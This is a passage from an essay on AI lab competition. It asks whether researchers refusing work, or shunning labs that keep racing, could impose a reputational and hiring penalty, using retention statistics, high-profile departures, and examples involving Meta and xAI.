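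The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. We would expect this if researchers preferred careful labs. But Anthropic was also growing very fast and its shares were rising in value, which gave people other reasons to join and stay. The figures also predate the bidding war that Meta started that summer.

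John Jumper's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a researcher's motive from a job change. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. When Kahn wrote about the move that month, Jumper had not publicly given a reason for it. Kahn, who had interviewed him several times, doubted that money was the main reason and guessed that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which was planning to do more in biology. Kahn's explanation did not involve safety.

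In the same week, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, also without explaining why. He had left Google before, in 2021, frustrated that it was too slow to turn its chatbot into a product. Google's shares fell by more than 5% after the two departures, so investors evidently think it matters where such people work. But if Shazeer left for the same reason as last time, Google lost him because it was too cautious.

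Axios reports that top researchers say they want computing power, influence over what their lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some also want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. A background in safety evidently doesn't always stop people from choosing to work on AI that improves itself. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up Thinking Machines this summer and was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to do that work.

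High pay doesn't always keep researchers at a lab. Meta spent heavily on star researchers and soon lost several of them, some to OpenAI. This suggests that a lab can suffer for being an unattractive place to work, but nobody has shown that they left because of Meta's attitude to safety.

Even if safety-minded researchers shunned a lab that carried on, it may employ too few of them for this to matter. In the earlier example, 200 people resign from the careful lab and 50 from its rival, which has only 50 safety-minded researchers left. If all 50 then left too, the rival would have lost 100 people, still half as many as the careful lab. It would lose as many only if its reputation also drove away people who don't share the refusers' fears.

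Those last 50 departures would also leave the rival with no safety-minded researchers. A penalty that works through recruitment therefore makes the composition effect worse at the lab where cautious people are scarcest. It would help supporters of refusal more if the rival struggled to hire talented people in general.

### Labs with little to lose

The Pentagon deal could embarrass OpenAI partly because the company had promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. A company that never made such a promise can't disappoint people by breaking it. Mark Zuckerberg dismissed his rivals' talk of doom on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. He mainly risked his standing with Meta's own staff, dozens of whom signed the letter. But the remark could also attract researchers who are tired of hearing that their work is dangerous. If a refusal left part of Anthropic without staff, Meta could present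 itself as the place for people who wanted to keep building AI.

xAI has even less of a reputation for caution to protect. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same amount it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Alberto's figures show Grok's share of the American app market rising from 1.6% to 15.2% between January 2025 and January 2026. The users who joined Grok that year either hadn't heard about its behaviour or didn't mind it enough to stay away.

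Opponents of refusal fear labs like these most, so the reputational penalty is weakest where it is most needed to answer the argument that refusal would backfire. The penalty would be stronger between Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for many of the same researchers and both say they want to pace frontier AI development.

Another difficulty is that people usually take time to change jobs. Suppose 10% of researchers refuse at a careful lab and 3% at its rival, roughly the shares of staff who signed the July letter at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the rival immediately lost another 7% because of its reputation, neither lab would gain on the other. If those researchers instead left steadily over the year, the rival would have to lose a total of about 17% by the end for the two labs to have lost the same amount of progress. By then the rival might also have automated much of their work.

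A company that expects to build AI capable of doing most jobs within a few years also has little reason to worry about a slow loss of recruits or customers. It may expect to repair any damage to its reputation with the money and influence it gains from winning.

Researchers could make the penalty arrive sooner by announcing it in advance. Alongside a conditional pledge to stop work, they could promise not to join any lab that refused to slow down for several years after its refusal, much as the students did with Palantir. Signers who were happy in their current jobs would give up little, and people at labs where nobody was ready to strike could sign too. Executives would know before the refusal began how many potential recruits they stood to lose. But a lab could still hire anyone who hadn't signed.
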